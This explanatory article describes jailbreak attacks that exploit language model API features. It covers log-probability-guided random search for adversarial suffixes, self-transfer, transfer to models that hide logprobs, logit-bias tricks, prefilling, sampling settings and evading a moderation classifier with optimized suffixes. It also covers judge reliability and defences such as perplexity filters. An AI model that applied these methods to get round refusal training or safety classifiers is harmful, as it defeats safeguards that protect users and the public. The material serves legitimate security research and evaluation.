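# Jailbreak attacks through language model APIs: log probabilities, prefilling and other request features

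## What a language model API lets a caller see and set

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are plain text that anyone could type into a chat window, but others depend on features that only an application programming interface (API) offers. An API lets a company's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The caller, usually a software developer, has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) but can fill in fields that a chat user never sees. These include standing instructions for the model, settings for how random its replies are, a required format for the answer and, on some models, the opening words of the reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model used to choose its words. Developers have ordinary uses for these features, but researchers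 have shown that attackers can use them too, and since 2024 providers have restricted or removed several of them.

### From tokens to log probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes a reply one token at a time. Given all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick one token at random. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn.

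The formula is the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and concentrates them on the most likely tokens when lowered.

Suppose a newspaper uses a model to sort headlines into sections, and for one headline only three tokens have any real chance. With invented logits, the arithmetic at temperature 1 and temperature 2 comes out like this:

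| Token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | Log probability (T = 1) | Probability (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 5 | 72.1% | −0.33 | 57.4% |
| Sports | 4 | 26.5% | −1.33 | 34.8% |
| Politics | 1 | 1.3% | −4.33 | 7.8% |

A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability. A token that is certain has a log probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. For example, if three tokens have log probabilities of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.2, the sequence has a log probability of −0.8, or a probability of about 45%.

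OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, includes an example in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. The model answered "Art", which had a log probability of −0.028 (97.23%), compared with −4.278 (1.39%) for "Sports". A developer can use such numbers to see how close the model came to writing a different word, which the text alone doesn't reveal, and to send doubtful cases to a human editor.

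### One request, field by field

The newspaper's request might contain the following fields. The names vary between providers.

| Field | Value in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sort each headline into Technology, Politics, Sports or Art | Gives the developer's standing instructions |
| Messages | The headline, after one headline with its correct section | Supplies the conversation so far |
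| Temperature | 0 | Makes the software take the most likely token each time |
| Output schema | An object with one entry, "section", and four permitted values | Fixes the form of the reply |
| Tool definition | "fetch_article", which takes a headline and returns the article | Offers the model a function it can ask for |
| Log probabilities | On, with the two likeliest tokens at each position | Adds probabilities to the response |

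The system prompt usually carries more authority than the user's messages. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the Claude API, lists a separate field for it, while OpenAI shows it as a message with the role "developer".

Every other message also has a role, user or assistant, and the caller supplies them all. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that its API is stateless. The server keeps no memory of the conversation, so the caller sends the full history each time. The earlier assistant turns don't have to come from Claude. In the newspaper's case, the developer made up one correct answer as a demonstration.

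Some models support prefilling, in which the caller ends the message list with an assistant message and the model continues from that message's final word. Other models return an error if the last message has the assistant role. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun. The caller writes the start of the reply up to an open bracket, so the natural next token is the letter of an answer.

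Temperature, one of several sampling settings, ranges from 0 to 2 in OpenAI's chat API, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Logit bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. In the table of invented logits, adding 2 to the logit for "Sports" would raise its probability from 26.5% to about 73%. Values at the extremes of the range ban a token or force the model to choose it.

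The output schema guarantees a reply that the newspaper's software can read. Tools let the model answer with a request to run a function. Each tool definition has a name, a description and a format for the function's arguments. The newspaper's software runs the function and sends the result back in a later message. The caller can let the model choose whether to call a tool, forbid tool calls, require one, or name the function the model must call.

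The response in this example contains an object with "Art" as its section, the reason generation stopped, a count of tokens used and, for each token of the reply, its log probability and those of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI allows at most 20 alternatives per position. Responses can also have fields for refusals. For example, Anthropic's sample response includes a category and a short explanation for a declined request.

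A request with all of these fields at once would fail on many current models. OpenAI warns that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* adds that the API does not show callers these reasoning tokens but bills for them. Reasoning models do not support log probabilities, according to an error message that a developer quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Anthropic's current reference lists no field for log probabilities, temperature or top-p.

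### How the messages become one sequence

The list of messages is a convenience for programmers. The model only continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates*. A chat template converts the list into that sequence by placing special tokens, reserved for marking structure, around each message to show who is speaking and where the turn ends. After the last message, it usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

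Even chat models built on the same base model can use different templates. Hugging Face compares two, both built on Mistral-7B, that use different markers. To prefill a reply, the software only has to leave off the token that would end the last assistant message, so the model treats the caller's words as the start of its own unfinished reply. The system prompt, conversation history and prefilled text therefore all reach the model in the same form, and only the special tokens and the model's training distinguish them.

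### What refusal training changes

After its first round of training, a model continues any text, harmful or harmless. Developers then train it further on conversations, which includes refusal training, or safety alignment. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this as guiding the model towards replies that people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful requests. After a harmful request, this training makes the model give high logits to tokens that begin a refusal and low logits to tokens that begin an answer. It does not reduce the probability of an answer to zero or reliably remove the underlying knowledge. A jailbreak shifts the probabilities back towards an answer. Many providers also run safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or replies and can block them regardless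 of what the main model writes.

### How researchers score an attack

To measure an attack, researchers need a set of harmful requests and a judge: a person, a rule or another model that decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally. For a harmful request R, find a prompt P such that

Judge(LLM(P), R) = yes

where LLM(P) is the model's reply to P. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack finds such a prompt. Their own test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted. On that measure they reported 100% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and most of the other models they attacked, all of which newer models have since replaced. They also cautioned that a perfect score does not always mean that the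 reply would be of any use to an attacker.

Judges vary widely in strictness, and the simplest look for keywords. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used one that counts a reply as a jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, is not an error or block message, and contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases. Such a judge is free and instant, but it also counts unusually worded refusals and nonsense as jailbreaks.

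StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own automated judge, uses a more demanding rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the reply was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Under this rubric, the judge must still round up when in doubt. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), found that earlier automated judges significantly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human ratings. This was partly because prompts that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse, so the model complies but produces little of value.

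The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used different judges to score the same 12 million replies from one small open model. The success rate per reply was 0.044, 0.003 or 0.0012, depending on the judge. A change of judge can also reverse which model looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a published attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

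Repeated attempts amplify the effect of a judge's false positives. If a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless replies, the reported success rate is about 1% with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts per request, where a single flagged reply counts as a success, the rate rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the errors are independent. This is also a practical concern for the 2024 results, because Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 100 restarts to reach a 100% success rate on Claude 2.1 and noted that GPT-4, as the judge, produced multiple false positives on that model.

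*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges' verdicts on replies from four open models against more than 6,600 human labels. In one comparison, the strongest attack appeared to be Best-of-N, which sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the most harmful-looking reply. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that really were harmful). For example, a reported success rate of 80% and a precision of 60% give a corrected rate of 48%.

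The same study found that judges did little better than chance on average. One of them, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered harmful requests. That figure leaves out the easy cases, mostly plain refusals, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compared six judges with human labels on two datasets, found the HarmBench classifier competitive and StrongREJECT consistently good, though the six differed substantially. The judges are probably adequate on ordinary replies but poor on the borderline ones that heavy sampling and optimization turn up.

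There is no agreed standard for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the judge's single verdict with a set of simpler tasks. This produces fewer false alarms but misses some jailbreaks, and the experiments covered only small models. Until a standard exists, a success rate means little without the name of the judge and the number of attempts.

### Feedback and control

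An attacker can use some fields of an API request to get feedback and others to control directly what the model reads or writes.

Log probabilities are the clearest example of feedback. Two versions of a prompt may both end in refusals that look the same as text. But if the log probability of a compliant first word was −9 for one version and −6 for the other, the second made that word about 20 times as likely. An attacker can keep the second version, change it slightly and try again.

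Prefilling is the clearest case of control because the caller writes the start of the model's response, rather than having to find a prompt that produces a compliant first word. System prompts, invented assistant turns, output schemas and tool definitions each give control over a different part of the sequence. Sampling settings change how the software draws tokens, which matters most to an attacker who can make many attempts.

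The 2024 attacks depended on which of these features each API offered. GPT-4o's API returned log probabilities, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used them to run an automated search of up to 10,000 steps. Anthropic's API did not return log probabilities, so the same search was impossible on Claude. But it did allow prefilling, and the attack that used prefilling needed no search.

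## Searching for adversarial suffixes with log probabilities

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless, that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. People rarely guess such strings, so attackers search for them by computer. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients (measures of how a small change to the input would alter the output) to choose which tokens to change. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which API callers don't have. But callers who can read log probabilities can use them to see which random changes to the suffix help. In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that this random search could overcome the refusals of many leading models, given a suitable prompt and a good starting point.

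### How the random search works

The attack places the harmful request in a prompt template that the researchers wrote by hand. The template gives the model rules about how to reply, including the words to open with. The suffix goes at the end and starts out 25 tokens long. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
2. Send the prompt and read the log probability of an agreeing word, usually "Sure", as the first token of the reply.
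3. Keep the change if that log probability rose, and undo it otherwise.

Formally, the search looks for a suffix s that maximizes

log p(t | P(R, s))

where R is the request, P(R, s) is the complete prompt and t is the target token. A run lasts up to 10,000 iterations. The researchers allowed up to 10 restarts, though one run was usually enough. They also tried "exactly" and "certainly" as target words but saw no improvement.

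Suppose the newspaper from the previous section runs a chatbot that declines to write poems, and a tester wants a limerick from it. With invented numbers, the search might begin like this:

| Step | Tokens changed | Log probability of "Sure" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | −9.0 | |
| 1 | 4 and 5 | −9.6 | Reject |
| 2 | 17 to 19 | −7.8 | Accept |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | −7.9 | Reject |
| 4 | 18 and 19 | −5.1 | Accept |

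The suffix from step 3 scores higher than the original, but the search rejects it because the suffix from step 2 scores higher still. After four steps, the probability of "Sure" has risen from about 0.01% to 0.6%, so the chatbot would still refuse almost every time. If the search continues until the log probability reaches −0.2, the chatbot will open with "Sure" about 82% of the time at temperature 1.

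Random search tries at most 10,000 suffixes in a run, although a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² suffixes of 25 tokens. It can succeed only if useful suffixes are fairly common and small improvements lead towards them. An experiment in *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that both are true. It compared an improved version of GCG with the same method without gradients, which chose replacement tokens at random. After 1,000 steps on Llama-2-7B, the random version had produced the exact target opening for 78% of requests. The version with gradients reached 94%, and the original GCG, which also uses gradients, reached 56%.

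A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust but doesn't necessarily improve the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, an open Google model, with 1,000 iterations for each length, and found that 25 tokens was close to the best. Longer suffixes ended with lower log probabilities on average, presumably because improvements were harder to find.

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only 20 tokens per position, so the search had no signal if "Sure" was not among them. The template usually prevented this by including an instruction to start with that word. The log probability of the first token also varied when the researchers sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. Because of this noise, a search that compares the scores of two suffixes will sometimes keep the worse one.

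How much this matters depends on the size of the improvements. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports noise with a standard deviation of 0.068 for one prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Noise of that size could easily reverse the decision in step 3 of the example, where the scores differ by 0.1, but not the one in step 4. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the search still worked on OpenAI's models, but randomness made it less effective.

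### Why one token can stand in for an answer

The attacker wants a harmful answer, but the search measures only the first token. Sitawarin and colleagues write the attacker's real objective as a sum over every possible reply y to a prompt x:

p(harmful | x) = Σ p(harmful | y) p(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many replies. It becomes easier to reason about if the replies fall into two groups, those that begin with the target token and those that don't:

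p(harmful | x) = a·h + (1 − a)·g

Here a is the probability that the reply begins with the target token, h is the probability that such a reply is harmful, and g is the probability that any other reply is harmful. Random search increases a. If h is 0.8 and g is close to zero, increasing a from 0.001 to 0.9 raises the chance of a harmful reply from under 0.1% to 72%. If h is only 0.1, the same increase in a raises the chance to only 9%.

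The first token is therefore a good substitute when h is high. This is often the case, because a model generates each token to fit the ones before it, and text that begins with "Sure" more often continues with help than with a refusal. The template makes help more likely by also prescribing the rest of the opening sentence.

However, the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of its reply, so a search that raises a can also lower h. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this with very long suffixes. When the suffix was 60 tokens long, the model often said "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. Suffixes of that length had the lowest attack success rate in their comparison, even though their average log probability was not the lowest.

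*AdvPrefix* (2024) examined attacks that optimize for a standard agreeing sentence and found that models often wrote the sentence but then gave an incomplete answer or one that didn't do what was requested. As the optimization progressed, refusals became rarer and these poor answers more common, so the overall failure rate hardly changed.

The choice of target matters too, because models tend to begin their replies in particular ways. Llama-3 often begins with "Here" but rarely with "Sure", according to *AdvPrefix*. Sitawarin and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-7B almost always starts its replies with a space token. Adding the space to the target raised GCG's success rate in producing the target from 56% to 76%.

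Some harmful replies don't begin with the target sentence, so g is not always zero. Sitawarin and colleagues obtained 37 successful jailbreaks of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only 6 repeated the target word for word. The others used a slightly different agreeing phrase or went straight into the content. Optimizing for the target still helped, presumably because it made other compliant openings more likely too. The link between producing the target and producing harmful content also differs between models. On Llama-2-7B, the same attack produced the exact target for 36% of requests and harmful content for 42%. On an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 18% and 84%.

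### Self-transfer and the starting point

Random search keeps a change to the suffix only if it raises the score, so it stalls when no small change does. This is more likely when the model is almost certain to refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues dealt with this by first running the search on an easier harmful request, then using the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder requests to the same model. They call this method self-transfer.

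In the newspaper example, a suffix that makes the chatbot write a limerick might give "Sure" a log probability of −3 when the tester attaches it to a request for a sonnet. The second search then starts at −3 instead of −9.

On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took about 21 minutes on one A100, a processor common in AI research. With self-transfer, fewer than 10% of requests needed that many, and most needed fewer than 200.

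Self-transfer works because a suffix found for one request often affects others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested this by pairing 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimized on a single request, with each of 741 harmful instructions. Most of the suffixes worked on at least 2% of the instructions. That threshold is low, and the suffixes varied greatly in strength, but a suffix doesn't have to succeed on a new request to be a useful starting point.

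Hayase and colleagues found that the starting point mattered even more in a different task, making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct write an exact harmful string. They started each search with a prompt that repeated the target string as many times as would fit. This prompt alone produced the target for 28% of the strings. When they reran the first 20 strings from random starting points, the attack succeeded on only two. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where the starting point makes little difference.

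Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of target. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked a model that gives yes-or-no decisions with probabilities. It used nine datasets and started each search with the strongest suffix from earlier tests on emails. Searches of up to 2,000 queries, which take about two minutes, reversed 58 of 180 decisions. The attack produced wrong answers rather than jailbreaks, but it used the same combination of numerical feedback and a reused suffix.

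### What each part of the attack added

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported separate results for the template, the search and self-transfer. All the figures below come from the test described in the previous section, which used 50 requests and GPT-4 as the judge. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
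| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, customized template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

On the Llama models, the template achieved nothing without the search. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not in the table, the template alone succeeded on 100% of requests. The standard template failed completely on GPT-4o, and adding random search barely helped. The researchers then wrote a customized version and refined it by hand on one example request, using log probabilities to guide their changes. That version succeeded on 72% of requests before any automated search.

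R2D2's developers used adversarial training, generating GCG attacks during training and teaching the model to refuse them. The model therefore learned to resist a request followed by a suffix. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests in an earlier evaluation, and random search with self-transfer did little better. Andriushchenko and colleagues then switched to a template that shows the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate, and changed the target word to match the new format. The new template succeeded on 90% of requests without a suffix, and random search added only the remaining 10 percentage points.

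The researchers conclude that evaluations should adapt the attack to each model. A fixed set of attacks would have made R2D2 look robust, and the template that broke it was much less effective on Llama-2. They customized their attacks for each model but not for each request, so they did the manual work only once per model.

This approach is better for showing that a model is vulnerable than for ranking models. The success rate was 100% on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but a general template was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4o required a new prompt, a search and a good starting point. The rates also don't include the hours that people spent on the templates.

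The choice of judge made little difference to most of the main results. For Llama-2-Chat-7B, the success rate was 90% according to a rule-based judge and 88% according to Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. But there were exceptions. When the researchers combined the template with an example, random search and self-transfer on the same model, GPT-4 counted 76% of requests as successes and the rule-based judge counted 16%.

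### Transfer to models that return no log probabilities

Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on Claude directly, so they optimized a suffix on GPT-4 and sent the finished prompt to Claude, with up to 100 attempts per request. The table shows their results with most of the template in the system prompt and, for comparison, their results for the template without a suffix.

| Model | Template alone, 1 attempt | With GPT-4 suffix, 1 attempt | With GPT-4 suffix, 100 attempts |
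|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% |

The suffix clearly transferred to Claude 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 2.0, nearly all of the attack's success came from the template, and on Claude Instant 1.2 the suffix seems to have made the attack less effective. Every attempt failed on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Transfer can therefore work against a model whose API hides log probabilities, but its success is hard to predict.

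The paper's 100% figure for Claude 2.1 comes from prefilling and includes the judge's false positives mentioned earlier. In the two false positives the paper prints, the model agreed to help and then copied the template's numbered outline without adding any content. GPT-4 gave both replies 10 out of 10, and the rule-based judge also accepted them. These replies show a weakness in the first-token objective as well as in the judges, since they opened exactly as the attacker wanted but contained nothing useful after that.

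Researchers only partly understand why suffixes transfer between models. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that many models have similar designs and overlapping training data, and that developers often train open models on the outputs of commercial ones. Suffixes do seem to transfer better between similar models. Hayase and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues' finding that suffixes from the open model Vicuna worked on GPT-4 in 46% of cases but on Claude in only 2%. When Hayase and colleagues tested different sizes of Vicuna, attacks transferred easily from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 33-billion-parameter one but poorly from the 7-billion-parameter model to either.

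Transferred suffixes are also much better at getting some kind of compliance than at getting specific words. When Hayase and colleagues required an exact harmful string, suffixes optimized on one open model never worked on another. An attack succeeded on 39% of the strings when it used one version of Vicuna for guidance but also queried the target, a smaller version.

Attackers can try to improve transfer by learning from many suffixes at once. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on GCG suffixes pooled from several model families, and the generator can then produce hundreds of candidates within seconds. Pooling is meant to give less weight to suffixes that exploit one model's training and more to patterns that several models share.

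### The query attacks that came before

Sitawarin et al. and Hayase et al. both published search attacks on OpenAI's API in February 2024. Their attacks were more complicated than random search on one token because they tried to raise the probability of an entire target sentence or string. The API then returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and for a safety-trained model these rarely included the target token.

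Both groups solved this with logit bias. They added a large bias b to the target token so that it appeared in the list, and then calculated what its log probability would have been without the bias. Sitawarin and colleagues' method compares the target with the model's original first choice in two queries:

log p(target) = log p′(target) − log p′(top) + log p(top) − b

Here p is a probability from the normal query, p′ is one from the biased query, and "top" is the token that ranked first in the normal query. Suppose the top token's log probability is normally −0.05. With a bias of 10 on the target, the target appears at −0.33 and the top token falls to −1.33. The target's true log probability is then −0.33 + 1.33 − 0.05 − 10 = −9.05. The calculation works because the bias changes the gap between the two logits by exactly b.

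This took many queries for long targets. An average AdvBench target has about 18 tokens, and each could need two queries, so scoring a single suffix could take 36 queries. With 32 candidates per step, a budget of 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided this by scoring only one token, which takes one query, and relying on the template to get that token into the list.

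The earlier attacks saved queries in other ways. Both stopped scoring a candidate once it was clearly worse than the others, and both used an open model on the attacker's own computer as a guide. The main attack by Sitawarin and colleagues used Vicuna-7B to propose 128 changes and select the 32 most promising, then sent only those to the API. The attacker could also train Vicuna on the target's replies during the attack to make it a better guide.

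| | Sitawarin and colleagues | Hayase and colleagues | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of the search | A target opening sentence | An exact harmful string | One agreeing first token |
| Needed from the API | Top-5 log probabilities and logit bias | Top-5 log probabilities and logit bias | Top-20 log probabilities |
| Local model | Vicuna-7B | Mistral 7B | None |
| Limit per target | 25,000 queries | $1 | 10,000 iterations per run |

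Sitawarin and colleagues read the replies themselves and counted an attack as successful only if the reply could help someone do harm. By that standard, the attack succeeded on 84% of 50 requests to a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% on a November 2023 version. Successful attacks on the older version took 2,800 queries on average, with a median of 1,200, and cost about $0.40. On the newer version, they averaged 6,100 queries and $0.88. Without the extra training of Vicuna, the success rates fell to 78% and 70%, and the costs were roughly 40% lower.

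They also tested a version that used random changes and no local model. It succeeded on 26% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 48% for the best version of the full attack, and cost less than half as much. The 26% rate is well below the 50% that Andriushchenko and colleagues reached with random search and a template, though the judges and search details differed.

Hayase and colleagues spent about $80 trying to produce 574 harmful strings. They produced 79.6% of the strings with a limit of 10 cents per string, and 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. String length was the main obstacle. With a 20-token prompt, they succeeded on 97.9% of strings that were no longer than the prompt, but often failed on longer ones. They retried 39 of these failures with a 40-token prompt and a $2 limit, and all 39 succeeded.

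The same group showed that attackers can also use a safety classifier's scores to evade it. OpenAI's moderation service returned a number for each category of harmful content. The researchers searched for suffixes that lowered the sum of those numbers and found one that kept 99.2% of new harmful strings from being flagged. The search took 2,000 requests to the service, which was free.

In March 2024, OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias no longer affected the log probabilities it returned, which disabled both attacks in their original form. The search by Andriushchenko and colleagues did not need logit bias, so it continued to work.

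### Results on newer models

The most thorough replication, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), covers open models. It reimplements the template and random search and compares this attack with four others on ten models, using a safety-focused system prompt throughout. Random search was the strongest attack on nearly every model, with an average success rate of 89%. GCG averaged 28%, and none of the others exceeded 22%. The models newer than those in the original paper were no harder to attack, with success rates of 97% on Llama-3.1-8B and 94% on both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma2-2B. But the success rate on Gemma-7B was only 46%, compared with 100% in the original paper.

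All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a replication of the full attack on a closed model from 2025 or 2026, probably in part because many current models don't return log probabilities. There is therefore little public evidence about whether the search would succeed on current commercial models if their log probabilities were available.

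Two studies from 2026 come close to answering this question, but neither does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) included the random search among five attacks on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. However, the study used copies of these models without the original safety training and then trained them to refuse again, so the results describe its training method rather than the released models.

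*Learning to Inject* (2026) used random search as a baseline for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The search used a score based on the outcome of the task and another model's preferences, rather than the log probability of an agreeing word. On 144 banking tasks, it succeeded at best 90% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 16% on the newer GPT-5-nano. Newer models may be harder to attack by random search, but the result could also depend on the task or the weaker feedback.

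Research on suffixes has continued on models whose weights are available. *Claudini* (2026) had an AI system design new optimization algorithms and tested them on an open safety classifier from OpenAI. The system optimized each suffix on one harmful request and tried it on 40 others. Such methods use access to the weights, which an API caller lacks, but some of the suffixes they find may transfer to models behind an API.

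### Defences against suffix searches

Adversarial training failed to protect R2D2 because it covered one form of attack and the researchers used another. Broader safety training may do better. Kumar and colleagues ordered their training examples from easy to hard, which reduced the average success rate of the five attacks by 16.5 percentage points compared with standard training on the same data. The average doesn't show how much the method helped against random search, and the tests covered only models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

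Providers can also look for odd text. Most optimized suffixes are strings of unrelated tokens, which score high on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is. Boreiko and colleagues used a simple version that depends only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. For a window of W tokens, it is

PPL = (Π 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/(W − 1))

where the product runs over the W − 1 pairs in the window and P is how often the second token follows the first in a collection of about a trillion tokens. If every pair had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. The filter rejected any prompt that contained an eight-token window with a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that let 99.9% of ordinary text through.

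The filter stopped the original random search almost entirely. The researchers then restricted the search to the 100,000 most common token pairs and accepted only changes that passed the filter, which raised the average success rate back to 82%, 7 points below the result with no filter. The filter reduced success most for Llama-2-7B, from 82% to 63%, and hardly at all for Llama-3.1-8B, from 97% to 96%. A stricter limit would block more attacks but also more legitimate prompts, such as those that contain code or unusual names.

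Perplexity filters also do little against a template that works without a suffix. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that handwritten jailbreaks have low perplexity, which makes them hard to detect this way.

*Snare* (2026) proposes a defence that tries to mislead the search by steering it towards "trap" suffixes that carry a recognizable fingerprint. The attacker may find a suffix that works, but the provider can then identify it and trace the attempt.

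A provider could also look for long runs of near-identical prompts, since each prompt in the search repeats the template and request of the one before with only a few tokens changed. Researchers call this stateful detection because the system has to store earlier queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a version for other machine learning models that checks whether a user's new queries are unusually similar to their recent ones. If the detector needs k stored queries before it can check the next one, and deletes its stored queries after each alarm, Q queries can trigger at most Q/(k + 1) alarms, rounded down. With k = 50, a search of 10,000 queries could trigger up to 196.

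This defence seems to be untested against suffix searches on language models, and Sitawarin and colleagues were unsure whether it would work. False alarms could be a serious problem, because many legitimate applications, like the newspaper's headline sorter, send thousands of requests that are identical except for one part. An attacker could also spread the search over several accounts, or use self-transfer to reduce the number of queries. In the example above, 200 queries could set off at most three alarms. An attacker who has already found a suffix on another model needs to send only the finished prompt, so there is no series of similar queries to detect.

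## Sampling settings and repeated queries

A model that refuses a request almost every time may still answer it occasionally, because the software picks each token at random. An attacker can keep sending the request until the model answers. Some APIs also let the attacker make an answer more likely by changing the sampling settings. Neither method needs log probabilities or an optimized suffix.

### What each setting does to a rare reply

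Take the newspaper's chatbot again, which declines to write poems. Suppose that when someone asks for a limerick, it opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and that no other opening is possible. A temperature of T raises the odds between the two tokens to the power 1/T:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

The odds of "Sure" are 1 to 99 at temperature 1 and 1 to √99, or about 1 to 10, at temperature 2.

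| Settings | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% |
| Temperature 1 | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 9.1% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.95 | 9.1% |
| Temperature 1, logit bias of 5 on "Sure" | 60% |

With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, "Sorry" alone exceeds the 95% threshold, so the software discards "Sure". At temperature 2, "Sorry" has only 90.9%, so "Sure" stays in if the software applies temperature before top-p. Top-k, which some APIs offer, works similarly but keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Low values of either setting can remove a rare opening. At high temperatures, however, moderate values can help an attacker by removing the thousands of very unlikely tokens that would turn the reply into nonsense.

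A logit bias of b multiplies a token's odds by eᵇ, so a bias of 5 makes the odds of "Sure" about 148 times as high. Because the bias applies at every position, a large one would also repeat "Sure" throughout the rest of the reply.

Temperature seems to matter more than top-p or top-k. *SafeChain* (2025) tested reasoning models and found that the safety score of R1-7B, a small model in DeepSeek's R1 series, fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Top-p and top-k had no significant effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attack success on one benchmark rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects.

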